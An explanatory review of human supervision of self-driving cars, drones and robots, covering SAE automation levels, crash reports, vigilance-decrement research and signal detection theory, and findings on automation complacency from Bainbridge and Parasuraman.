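# Human inattention and the limits of human oversight for autonomous robots and vehicles

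## What human supervision of an autonomous machine involves

A person supervising an autonomous machine watches it, or stays on call, while its own software controls its movement, and steps in when the software fails. Drivers do this in cars that steer themselves, trained operators do it for drones and robots, and staff in distant offices help driverless taxis when the software cannot work out how to proceed. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

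Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity. Somebody has to assign a person to it, train them and give them a way to intervene, so a person who just happens to be nearby does not count. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which the person is responsible for harm but has no means of preventing it.

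### The supervisor's four jobs

A person supervising a moving machine has to notice a hazard, notice that the machine has not handled it, decide what to do, and act in time to help. Gaube and colleagues describe much the same loop for all kinds of AI systems, in which the supervisor monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, and intervenes.

The supervisor must do all four jobs in sequence, and supervision fails if any one of them goes wrong. If p₁ to p₄ are the chances of succeeding at each job once the earlier ones have gone well, the chance that supervision works is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄. With an illustrative figure of 95% for each, the product is about 81%, so nearly one machine failure in five gets past a supervisor who seems quite competent at every job. To catch 99 failures in 100, the person would need to succeed about 99.75% of the time at each job.

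In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using its hands-free driving system hit a stationary Honda in its lane at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had failed to notice the hazard. Moments earlier the car in front had swerved to miss the Honda, a strong clue that something was ahead. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the infotainment system had distracted the Ford's driver, who relied too heavily on the automation. The Ford's data show no braking or steering by the driver or the car before the impact.

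A person supervising an autonomous machine must both see a hazard and realise that the machine is not responding to it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes a test-track experiment at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers. After 30 minutes of highly reliable automated driving, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the path and their hands on the wheel. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. Some may also have assumed that nobody on a test track would let them hit anything, so the percentage may not carry over to public roads.

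Waiting to see whether the machine will react also leaves the supervisor less time to act. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), a simulator study, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later, and with less time left before a collision, when the car was steering itself than when they drove by hand.

Deciding how to respond can be hard. Braking is often the right choice, but hard braking on a motorway risks a collision from behind, and a swerve may put the car in someone else's path. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman puts the delay between a problem becoming visible and the start of a response at a fraction of a second in the best case, and tens of seconds when the situation requires thought.

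The person then has to act, and the controls have to allow it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 drivers in a simulator on a two-way rural road, where the automated steering followed a path into the side of a motorcycle without warning. Only the driver's steering could prevent the crash. In one version, the driver and the automation applied force to the wheel simultaneously; in the other, any push by the driver above a small threshold disengaged the automation. Drivers felt less in control partly because of resistance from the wheel. The drivers were all young and came from one university's community, and George and colleagues treat the findings as preliminary. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) measured responses to failures of automated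 steering. Response times varied with the severity of the failure and how mentally busy the driver was, and the model built on those data predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible situations.

### Who watches at each level of driving automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, provides an agreed vocabulary for dividing this work between person and machine in road vehicles. It sorts driving features into six levels, mostly according to two questions from a flow chart that SAE International drew up for designers. The first is whether the feature needs supervision while it is working normally. A feature that does, and that controls both steering and speed, is Level 2. For a feature that needs no such supervision, the second question is whether it relies on the driver to take over when it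 stops working normally. If it does, it is Level 3, and otherwise it is Level 4 or 5.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver, the whole time | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System, within set limits | System | A person who may look away but must take over when asked |
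| 4, driverless operation (formally "high driving automation") | System, within set limits | System | System |
| 5, full automation | System, wherever a human could drive | System | System |

Most driving automation on sale today is Level 2, according to George and colleagues. Level 3 gives the person a different kind of task. A Level 3 car issues a takeover request, a signal telling the person to resume control, and keeps driving for at least several seconds after that. The person must be receptive to the signal but need not watch for problems. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm, which people can do without monitoring it beforehand.

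The levels describe the roles that designers assign, not how well the human or the machine performs them. A driver who ignores the road at Level 1 or 2 is still the driver under the standard. Koopman points out that a car that crosses a continent without a single intervention is still Level 2 if its manufacturer intends a human to supervise it. The assigned role also affects who gets blamed. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) notes that drivers need time to regain awareness of a situation and that a sudden failure may not leave enough, so a driver can be blamed for not doing something that was impossible.

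### Design limits, silent failures and safe stops

Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions engineers designed it for. BlueCruise, the Ford system in the San Antonio crash, allows hands-free driving only on certain highways with dedicated entrance and exit ramps, for which the car has detailed maps. Lane width and the tightness of curves also matter. A driver can easily check the type of road, but other limits are harder to check. Koopman asks how faded a lane marking can be before a camera loses it, and how a driver is supposed to know when the paint has faded that far if the car gives no notice.

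A silent failure is one that the machine does not detect and so gives no warning of. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical form in a car, in which the automation misses a hazard or plans a path into one and keeps driving without issuing a takeover request. In the Delft simulator, for example, the automation steered towards the motorcycle as though the road were clear. Wang and colleagues think such failures are likely to be more common at Level 2 than failures that come with a request, although most research has dealt with requests.

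Sometimes a machine is designed not to react. Above 65 mph, the Ford's cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have only ever registered as stationary. Ford chose this because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars to the sensors, and needless braking at high speed is also dangerous. The cruise control is working as intended, but to the driver this looks the same as a failure, and the NTSB notes that the owner's manual does not specifically mention the rule.

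When a journey cannot continue, the goal is to reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state. At Level 4 the machine must do this without human help. SAE International gives the example of a driverless vehicle in a city centre that develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons assistance.

### Three ways of arranging the people

The SAE levels cover only motor vehicles on roads, so they don't apply to drones or warehouse robots. A classification based on the person's role in controlling the machine applies more widely.

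A person may watch one machine continuously and do all four jobs. Examples include the driver of a partly automated car, a safety driver (a trained person who sits in a test vehicle to intervene when the automation errs), and an operator who walks behind a legged robot with a hand controller.

Alternatively, one person may be on call for many machines, each of which works unwatched until its software detects a problem and sends a request. Robotaxi companies work this way. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company has about 70 remote staff on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles. They do not continuously monitor any vehicle, but answer questions sent by the car, which can use or reject their advice. This is called remote assistance, whereas in remote driving a distant person steers and brakes directly. In one of SAE International's examples of remote assistance, a driverless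 vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the vehicle to go on. The person made the decision, but the vehicle first had to detect the object and stop. If the software misses a problem, it sends no request, and the person on call has no chance to catch the error.

Delivery drones and pavement delivery robots usually fit the on-call pattern too, though an operator may take direct control of a pavement robot at an awkward crossing or watch several drones on one screen. Drones may also be harder to monitor than cars. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated ground vehicle and a simulated drone as other vehicles closed in on them. Participants rated their awareness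 lower and their workload higher with the drone. At most three vehicles closed in at a time in both cases, but they could come from eight positions on one plane around the ground vehicle and from 14 positions at three heights around the drone. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the extra dimension from the effect of having more places to watch, and it relies on participants' own ratings.

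An autonomous machine may also have no human supervisor. A warehouse robot that carries shelves across a floor closed to people comes close to this, because nobody watches the individual robot and the closed floor removes much of the danger. A legged robot making an inspection round alone at night has no watcher either. Nobody supervises a robotaxi's second-by-second safety, since its remote staff neither watch the road nor control the brakes.

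The type of machine does not determine how a human supervises it, and the official label may not either. Koopman describes a possible case in which one remote supervisor watches ten robotaxis at once, and the manufacturer still classes them as Level 2 on the grounds that a human is supervising.

### Why learned software is harder to watch

Older automation mostly followed rules that an engineer wrote and an operator could learn. Conventional cruise control holds a set speed and does not respond to traffic, so a driver who catches up with a lorry knows to brake. Learned software gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from a written rule for each situation, so users have no list of the cases in which it will fail. Gaube and colleagues add that such systems are probabilistic and opaque, and that their performance can drift over time, so a user's past experience with a system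 may not reliably predict how it will perform.

Koopman separates limitations, which a supervisor can predict and manage, from misbehaviours, which surprise the supervisor. If a car is not designed to detect traffic lights, the driver handles every light. A car that recognises vertical traffic lights but not horizontal ones has a limitation that few drivers would guess. By this reasoning, a car that stops at most traffic lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none, because its driver is less likely to know when to brake.

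A supervisor may see nothing in the scene to suggest that the machine is about to make a mistake. Tesla drivers quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) reported sudden hard braking for no visible reason. One was on an interstate in perfect weather when the car dropped from 80 mph to about 40 almost instantly. Another was in open desert with no other cars around. Drivers linked the problem to Tesla's move from radar to cameras, but their reports do not establish the cause. A sensible person would relax in these conditions, so a supervisor who saves attention for scenes that look difficult will be least ready in them.

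People learn to anticipate a machine's failures only if those failures happen often. If lane keeping struggles wherever an exit ramp splits off, Koopman expects drivers to notice and be ready for it. But they get no practice with a fault that appears once in many thousands of miles.

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) sets three conditions for a credible safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, when developers test with a human supervisor. The supervisor must be alert and able to respond in time, the supervisor must manage the failure adequately, and the machine's failures must be of a kind that a human can supervise. Training and discipline in the supervisor cannot meet the last condition. Even alertness is doubtful over a long shift, because people tend to detect less the longer they watch. This leaves open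 what a developer must show before releasing a machine when nobody can rely on a person watching it.

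## How detection falls with time on watch

Psychologists call the fall in a person's detection of rare signals, or the slowing of their responses, over time on watch the vigilance decrement. The problem first drew attention in the Second World War, when British aircrews over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that indicated a U-boat. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The crews were well trained and had every reason to do the job properly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book from the US National Academies. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

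### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's experiment, published in 1948, reproduced the tedium of radar work but little else. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved in a circle over a plain white surface, one equal step per second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and the participant had to report it.

Skips came about 12 times per half-hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. Shalev gives 12 in 20 minutes, and the two figures agree if ten minutes without a skip followed each batch of 12. At 12 per half-hour, one movement in 150 was a skip, and a two-hour session contained 48 skips.

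*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which some participants watched for one hour, others for two, and a third group for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between. In the two-hour sessions, detection dropped by about 10% after the first half-hour, then fell more slowly through the other three. The people who took a break recovered completely.

Mackworth also tried giving people a second thing to attend to. One group watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply after the only message, which came an hour in and told them to try harder. Another group had a display board with an aircraft on it. Mackworth told them that the aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour, and that they should be on high alert and expect more signals then, but the warning had no effect. *The vigilance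 decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, adds that feedback on performance could also reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive did nothing. So the telephone call may have worked because it interrupted the watch, regardless of the message. This is discouraging for anyone relying on briefings and owner's manuals to keep drivers alert, though a warning about an imaginary aircraft is a poor substitute for real danger.

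Later researchers found the same decline in many other tasks. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it comes in the first 15. In very demanding conditions it can begin within a few minutes.

The size of the loss is harder to establish. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces three curves from different laboratories. In one, detection falls from about 85% of signals to about 75%, and in the other two it falls from around 70% to just above 50%. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals and concluded that the loss was small for stationary signals and larger for moving ones, perhaps because following movement also tires the eyes. He noted that most researchers averaged their results over blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the steepest part of the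 curve, and that few had properly measured how well people could detect the signal when fresh. The percentages from these experiments can't be applied to drivers or robot operators.

### Sensitivity and caution

People may miss more signals because they have become worse at telling signals from harmless events, or because they can tell the two apart as well as before but want to be surer before they respond. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, uses false alarms to distinguish these explanations.

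Let H be the hit rate, the share of signals that the observer reports. Let F be the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that the observer wrongly reports as signals. For someone supervising a car, a hit is stepping in when the car is about to hit something, and a false alarm is braking for nothing. The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence, that signals give more on average, and that the evidence from each kind of event scatters in a bell curve. The observer responds when the evidence passes a threshold. Two measures follow:

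- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two bell curves. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them, and a higher c means a more cautious observer. Rearranging gives z(H) = d′/2 − c, so a fall in hits splits into a part due to lower sensitivity and a part due to greater caution.

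Suppose an observer's hit rate (H) falls from 0.90 to 0.70 during a watch. If the false-alarm rate (F) stays at 0.05, sensitivity (d′) falls from 2.93 to 2.17. If F also falls, from 0.05 to 0.02, d′ falls only to 2.58, and roughly three-quarters of the fall in z(H) comes from the observer's greater caution. The table shows two more ways to reach the same hit rate.

| What happens during the watch | H | F | d′ | c |
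|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Hits fall, false alarms stay the same | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Hits and false alarms both fall | 0.70 | 0.02 | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| The observer only becomes more cautious | 0.70 | 0.008 | 2.93 | 0.94 |
| The observer takes in nothing for 22% of the time | 0.70 | 0.039 | 2.29 | 0.62 |

The last row describes someone who daydreams or looks away for about a fifth of the watch but performs as well as ever the rest of the time. The formulas give lower sensitivity and greater caution for this person, although the person's actual sensitivity and caution while paying attention haven't changed.

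Only F distinguishes the last four rows, and F is hard to measure when it is small. In a block with 300 harmless events, an F of 0.02 means six false alarms and an F of 0.008 means two or three. Much of the argument about what declines depends on counts this low.

*The vigilance decrement* traces that argument from 1963, when two teams applied the theory to long watches and disagreed. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers became more cautious but stayed just as sensitive, even though hits had not fallen in their experiment. J. Mackworth and Taylor had people watch for brief pauses in a steadily moving clock hand and found that sensitivity fell. In 1979 Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results. Observers in his experiment grew more cautious in every condition, but their sensitivity fell only when events came quickly, at 30 a minute rather than 15, and they had to compare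 each event with a remembered standard. But in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority, including many with slower and easier tasks.

Thomson and colleagues challenged that conclusion in 2016. They argued that modern vigilance tasks are so short or easy that people make almost no false alarms from the start. The false-alarm rate (F) then has no room to fall, so growing caution looks like falling sensitivity. To test this, they asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures. One group also saw words for other animals, which tempted them into false alarms. When Thomson and colleagues analysed only the targets and these tempting words, caution still grew but sensitivity did not fall. Critics replied that they had passed over much of the older evidence, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with the critics.

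Whether sensitivity appears to fall also depends on the statistic used. In simulations, McCarley and colleagues showed that A′, a popular substitute for d′, drops when an observer becomes more cautious, even if true sensitivity stays constant. McCarley and Yamani then fitted curves to people's responses at different signal strengths and found lower sensitivity, greater caution and more lapses (moments when the person fails to respond) over time. Another team applied that method to a much larger data set and still found more lapses, but no loss of sensitivity.

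The case that observers become more reluctant to respond and have lapses of attention looks stronger than the case that their perception dulls, at least when a fresh observer would see the signal easily. A company that runs test vehicles can probably make its safety drivers less reluctant to intervene by not penalising needless interventions. Lapses are harder to deal with, because no policy on interventions helps a driver who has taken nothing in, and a camera that tracks gaze may miss a lapse that happens while the driver's eyes are on the road.

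### Why attention gives out

Overload theories attribute the decline to the effort of watching, which uses up the observer's limited attention faster than it recovers. If they are right, detection should fall faster when the watch is harder, get worse with extra tasks, and improve with rest.

Mackworth's breaks fit this account, and so do some results from simulated driving. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee and colleagues had people watch the road for hazards from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. Detection fell steeply as the drive went on, and responses slowed. Participants also rated the job as demanding and distressing, even though they had little else to do. The study was small, with 22 participants and 15 critical events per drive, according to *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review of research on attention in partly automated cars. In a 2019 follow-up,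 Greenlee and colleagues made the location of hazards less predictable and events more frequent. People detected hazards less well when the task was harder. Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, take this as a sign of overload.

But harder tasks do not always bring a steeper decline. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people watched three displays at once and their performance began to decline from the first signal. In other experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and their performance declined little or not at all, although they missed many signals throughout. The overload account is also hard to refute, because nobody measures the supply of attention directly. Researchers mostly infer that it has run low from a drop in performance.

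The underload account, by contrast, attributes the decline to the job being too dull. With nothing happening, the observer's arousal sinks and their mind wanders. If that is right, a little extra stimulation should help. Heart rate and breathing slow during long watches, according to research that Mishler and Chen cite, and drivers report more mind-wandering after supervising an automated car than after driving by hand. *Underload on the Road* adds that drivers often rate their workload as lower after supervising than after driving, which seems to conflict with the strain that Greenlee's participants reported. One proposed explanation is passive fatigue. Paying attention to a dull task takes effort even when the task demands little, so a person can be bored and worn out at once.

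Mishler and Chen tested whether detection falls because people are overloaded or because they are underloaded. They showed 117 people, mostly students of about 20, a 45-minute video of a drive in a partly automated car. About 1,350 vehicles passed in the opposite lane, and participants had to press the space bar when they saw one cross the centre line, which 68 did. A control group did only this. A second group also answered eight simple spoken questions during the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third group instead answered eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 mph, and had to look around for the answer. If people were overloaded, both sets of questions should have made detection worse. If they were underloaded, both should have improved it, and the road questions should have helped more because they were more engaging.

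Neither prediction was correct. The general-knowledge group detected 98.0% of the hazards, against 94.5% in each of the other two groups, and its hit rate stopped falling after an early dip. The road questions made no difference. Mishler and Chen conclude that both causes are at work. In their account, any question makes the driver more alert, but a question that requires visual search competes with watching for hazards and cancels the benefit. This explanation is plausible, though they arrived at it after seeing the results.

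Mishler and Chen also report a loss of sensitivity, but they measured it with A′, which can fall when only caution has changed. Across all three of their groups, hits fell from 98.7% in the first quarter of the watch to 93.8% in the last, while false alarms stayed between 2% and 3.5%. Putting their group averages into the formulas for sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) gives rough estimates, with d′ falling from about 4.2 to 3.6 and c rising from about −0.15 to 0.25. Both therefore changed, and caution accounts for a little more than half of the fall in z(H), the z-score of the hit rate.

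An opportunity-cost account holds that attention drifts because other uses of it become more attractive the longer a quiet road offers nothing, not because a supply of it runs out. Attention should then return quickly, without any rest, once watching seems worthwhile again. The jump in detection after Mackworth's telephone message fits this well. His danger-zone warning does not, because it gave people a reason to watch and changed nothing. The radar crews do not fit either, because they already had a strong reason to watch when a missed blip could mean sunk ships. Thomson and colleagues propose a related theory, in which a person's total capacity stays the same but mind-wandering takes a growing share of it as control over attention weakens.

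Changing expectations may explain part of the decline, without any fatigue or boredom. Participants usually practise with far more signals than they later see. In Mishler and Chen's practice session, hazards appeared three times a minute, compared with 1.7 times a minute in the drive itself. People therefore start out expecting too many signals and respond too readily, then become more cautious as they adjust. In 1978 Craig analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this as a major reason for growing caution. It can't be the only reason, because Mishler and Chen's three groups had the same practice but became cautious to different degrees. It is still a problem for supervisors of autonomous machines, because people watching a machine that seldom fails learn not to expect failures. A related but separate problem is that people check reliable machines less.

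*The vigilance decrement* holds that each of the theories is partly right and that how much each one explains depends on the situation. That seems right, since a safety driver in dense city traffic and a motorist on an empty motorway at night may both miss a hazard after 40 minutes, but for quite different reasons.

### Supervising a car compared with driving it

People also tire when they drive manually, so a decline during automated driving is weak evidence against automation unless it is steeper than the decline during manual driving. Greenlee and colleagues (2022) compared the two in a 40-minute simulated drive. According to *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025), hits fell whether people drove or supervised. Supervisors also lost sensitivity and became more prone to false alarms over time, while manual drivers stayed steady on both measures. The rise in false alarms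 is hard to reconcile with Mishler and Chen's finding that participants grew more cautious, and it suggests that something besides caution changes when people supervise a car.

In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had participants drive a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue on real roads, both manually and with the Level 2 system on. While driving, participants responded as quickly as possible to a test signal, and the researchers compared their response times over eight consecutive periods. Performance worsened over time, and it worsened more with the automation on. Responses were slowest in the Volvo. Biondi and colleagues attribute the differences between cars to the design of the in-car displays and controls. If they are right, manufacturers have some influence over how fast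 drivers' attention declines. Response times to a test signal measure readiness, but they don't show how many real hazards a driver would miss.

Scanlon and colleagues used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head, to look for signs of the decline. Their 28 participants, aged about 27 on average, each spent an hour driving a simulator by hand and another hour supervising it. The researchers measured the strength of alpha and theta waves, which increases with mental fatigue, and of beta waves, which earlier work links to the effort of staying alert. All three were stronger when people supervised than when they drove. All three also rose over the hour in both conditions, as did the share of time that participants' eyes were closed. When people drove by hand, they also wandered more within their lane as the hour went on.

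The brain signals changed earlier in the drive than the behavioural measures. That could make EEG useful in a supervised car, where the driver isn't steering and so produces no lane-keeping data. Participants wore a conventional 24-electrode cap over a lighter set of 10 electrodes designed to fit around the ear, and both recorded the same pattern. But these signals are signs of fatigue, and Scanlon and colleagues do not establish how strong an alpha wave has to be before a driver misses a stopped car.

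A simulator study that counted missed hazards, a road study that timed responses and a laboratory study of brain waves all found that supervising is worse for attention than driving. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, but none of the studies measured how much it adds to the risk of a crash.

### Whether laboratory results apply on the road

Mackworth's results may not carry over to driving on real roads. His participants watched a pointer on a white surface, while a driver has scenery, passengers and other traffic, and looks out for things that matter.

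In *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) examined how closely driver vigilance tasks resemble the classic vigilance situation. They used the most-cited vigilance papers of each decade since the 1940s to list 18 features that define that situation, including a person working alone, rare and unpredictable signals, frequent similar events that mean nothing, a long and monotonous task, and no feedback on performance. They then checked 69 tasks from 39 publications on driver vigilance against the list. Tasks unrelated to driving itself, such as pressing a button on hearing a tone, shared 64% of the features on average, while actual driving tasks shared 36%. The best match among the driving tasks had 12 of the 18.

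Those numbers are weaker evidence against the laboratory tasks than they appear, because researchers left 46% of the driving tasks' features unspecified. Only about 18% of the features contradicted the classic pattern. Researchers reported how often signals occurred in just 21% of the driving tasks. It is fairer to say that nobody knows how closely driving resembles Mackworth's clock than to say that the two are different.

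The review also covers only publications up to 2014, and in its driving tasks people mostly had to hold a speed or a lane position themselves. A partly automated car controls the steering and speed while the person watches. Supervising one is probably closer to watching Mackworth's clock than ordinary driving is.

Laboratory studies still differ from real supervision, and the differences do not all bias the results in the same direction. *Underload on the Road* cites an analysis of one automated vehicle on public roads that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every 2.3 to 3.8 hours at 65 mph. Participants in Mishler and Chen's experiment saw a hazard about every 35 seconds. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so laboratory studies may overestimate how well supervisors detect hazards. Events on a road also come at irregular intervals, and experiments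 have found that these are harder to detect than regularly spaced events because the observer never knows when it is safe to rest.

The decline may be smaller on real roads than in laboratory tests. Many road hazards are large and stay in view for seconds, whereas a skip of the pointer in Mackworth's clock test lasts only a moment. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals better the longer they last, up to about four seconds. Experienced drivers may also recognise common hazards with little effort, and Fisk and Schneider found in 1981 that detection that had become automatic through practice did not decline over a watch. Simulators may also exaggerate the monotony of driving. In Cabrall and colleagues' sample, other traffic was present in 91% of the driving tasks on real roads but only 48% of those in simulators.

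Better experiments would help, but they are hard to design because real failures are rare. At one intervention every 150 to 250 miles, a driver would need roughly 35 to 58 hours on the road to encounter the 15 critical events that Greenlee and colleagues used. Researchers therefore either present hazards unrealistically often or stage a single one. Nine of the 21 experiments that *Underload on the Road* tabulates used one critical event per drive. A single event is more surprising, as a real failure would be, but researchers cannot use it to track how one person's detection changes from minute to minute.

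### Breaks and other ways to restore attention

*Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments* (Prendez, 2026), a University of Washington doctoral thesis, reviewed 52 studies and identified 18 strategies for keeping people vigilant. Prendez judged four groups of strategies the most sustainable in real-world use: sleep and breaks, things that people ingest, meditation and mindfulness, and changes to the task or its setting. A strategy that people can keep up in practice may still have only a small effect.

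Breaks are among the best-supported remedies. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after half an hour off, and much shorter pauses can also help. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which Jenkins interrupted people for 30 seconds every five minutes, which markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. A company that tests vehicles could put two safety drivers in each car and have them swap every half-hour, at the cost of a second salary. A commuter alone in a partly automated car could instead stop, or switch the automation off and drive for a while. Alternating between the two modes might slow the decline, since driving by hand is easier on attention, but Scanlon and colleagues tested the modes only in separate hour-long drives, so we can't tell from their data whether it does.

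Giving people a brief extra task now and then is a simpler remedy. In Mishler and Chen's study, asking participants eight questions over 45 minutes cut the share of missed hazards from about 5.5% to 2%. They also cite older work in which a brief voice task every 15 minutes improved lorry drivers' performance in a simulator, and another study in which air traffic controllers' performance stopped declining once they had to click on each aircraft that entered their airspace. But the extra task has to be short and occasional. Continuous tasks that load the memory make the decline steeper, and using a mobile phone makes people worse at noticing hazards when they drive manually. Mishler and Chen also made sure that no question coincided with a hazard, which would be impossible to guarantee in a car that had failed to detect the hazard.

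Stimulants help to a limited extent. Mackworth found that amphetamines improved performance for a short time, and caffeine has reduced the decline even in jumping spiders. Neither is a strong basis for a safety case. Caffeine may help a tired operator finish a shift, but if the operator needs it, the shift is probably too long.

Feedback helped in Mackworth's experiments because the experimenter knew when each skip occurred and could say whether the participant had caught it. On the road, nobody tells drivers about hazards they missed that caused no harm. A test company could give its safety drivers similar feedback by reviewing recordings with them after each shift, but it would arrive hours late.

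Fisk and Schneider's result suggests training people until detection becomes automatic, which took several hundred trials in their experiment. This requires a signal that trainers can define and repeat. It might suit an operator who watches for one known fault, such as a warehouse robot dropping its load. It is less useful for someone supervising learned software, because the software's next mistake may not look like any of its previous ones.

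Alerts can bring a driver's attention back when it is needed. In Prendez's simulator study, drivers took over faster after an urgent, emergency-style warning than after a calmer one. But a silent failure triggers no alert to help a driver whose attention has drifted.

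## Why people watch reliable machines less

The vigilance decrement builds up within a session, and a break undoes much of it. People can also check a machine less from one week to the next, as it keeps working and they come to trust it. Rest doesn't reverse this second decline. Researchers call it automation complacency when people check an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. A company can limit the vigilance decrement by swapping its safety drivers every half-hour, but the drivers may still trust the car too much.

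### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers met this problem in industrial plants long before self-steering cars went on sale. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about the control rooms of process plants, where automatic controllers ran normal operation and a person took over when something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that designers automated these plants partly because they thought operators were unreliable, but then left those operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate.

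One of the jobs left to operators was monitoring the automation. Engineers had installed the controller because it did the work better than the operator, yet they wanted the operator to confirm that it was working properly. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and considers more factors, the operator can't check those decisions as they are made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

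Bainbridge thought that people could not watch for rare faults, so automatic alarms had to do it. But somebody still has to notice when an alarm stops working, and she expected operators to monitor badly once the equipment had run acceptably for a long time. Some plants made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

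Operators who seldom take control also lose the skill to do it. Someone who used to run a process smoothly may, after monitoring it for a long time, handle it like a beginner, overcorrecting and waiting to see what happens. Operators usually have to take over when the process is already misbehaving, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would lack that experience. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

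Her paper is an argument from industrial experience and earlier studies. She did not measure how much less people check as a machine gets better.

### What the experiments found

Most later work on complacency builds on an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Volunteers used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which the volunteers had to catch.

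Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some people the automation caught 14 of them (87.5%) in every block, and for others it caught nine (about 56%). For another group, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Its average rate over the session was about midway between the two constant rates, so it differed from the other versions mainly in that its performance varied.

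People caught 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when its reliability kept changing. Both groups did the same tasks for the same time, so tiredness can't explain the gap. The gap took about 20 minutes to appear, which suggests that people needed to see a stretch of consistent behaviour before they began to watch less closely.

When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the joystick and fuel tasks, people caught failures very efficiently whether the automation's reliability was constant or varied. Complacency in this experiment therefore arose because people had other tasks to attend to and the automation had given them no reason to keep checking the gauges. A driver in a partly automated car officially has no other task, but may still turn to a phone.

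Even the better automation in this experiment failed every five minutes. A machine reliable enough to sell fails far less often, and an experiment this short could not show how people behave after months without a failure.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. The review also covered automation bias, the tendency to accept what a decision aid recommends, or to miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. This bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

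Letting people experience failures in training may still help. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some trainees to a few failures of an automated fault-diagnosis aid before the main test. Those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though not completely. Bainbridge had advised against making a machine fail on purpose while people rely on it, because operators would stop trusting it, but these failures happened during training. A developer could stage failures for its safety drivers on a closed track if it knows what the failures look like.

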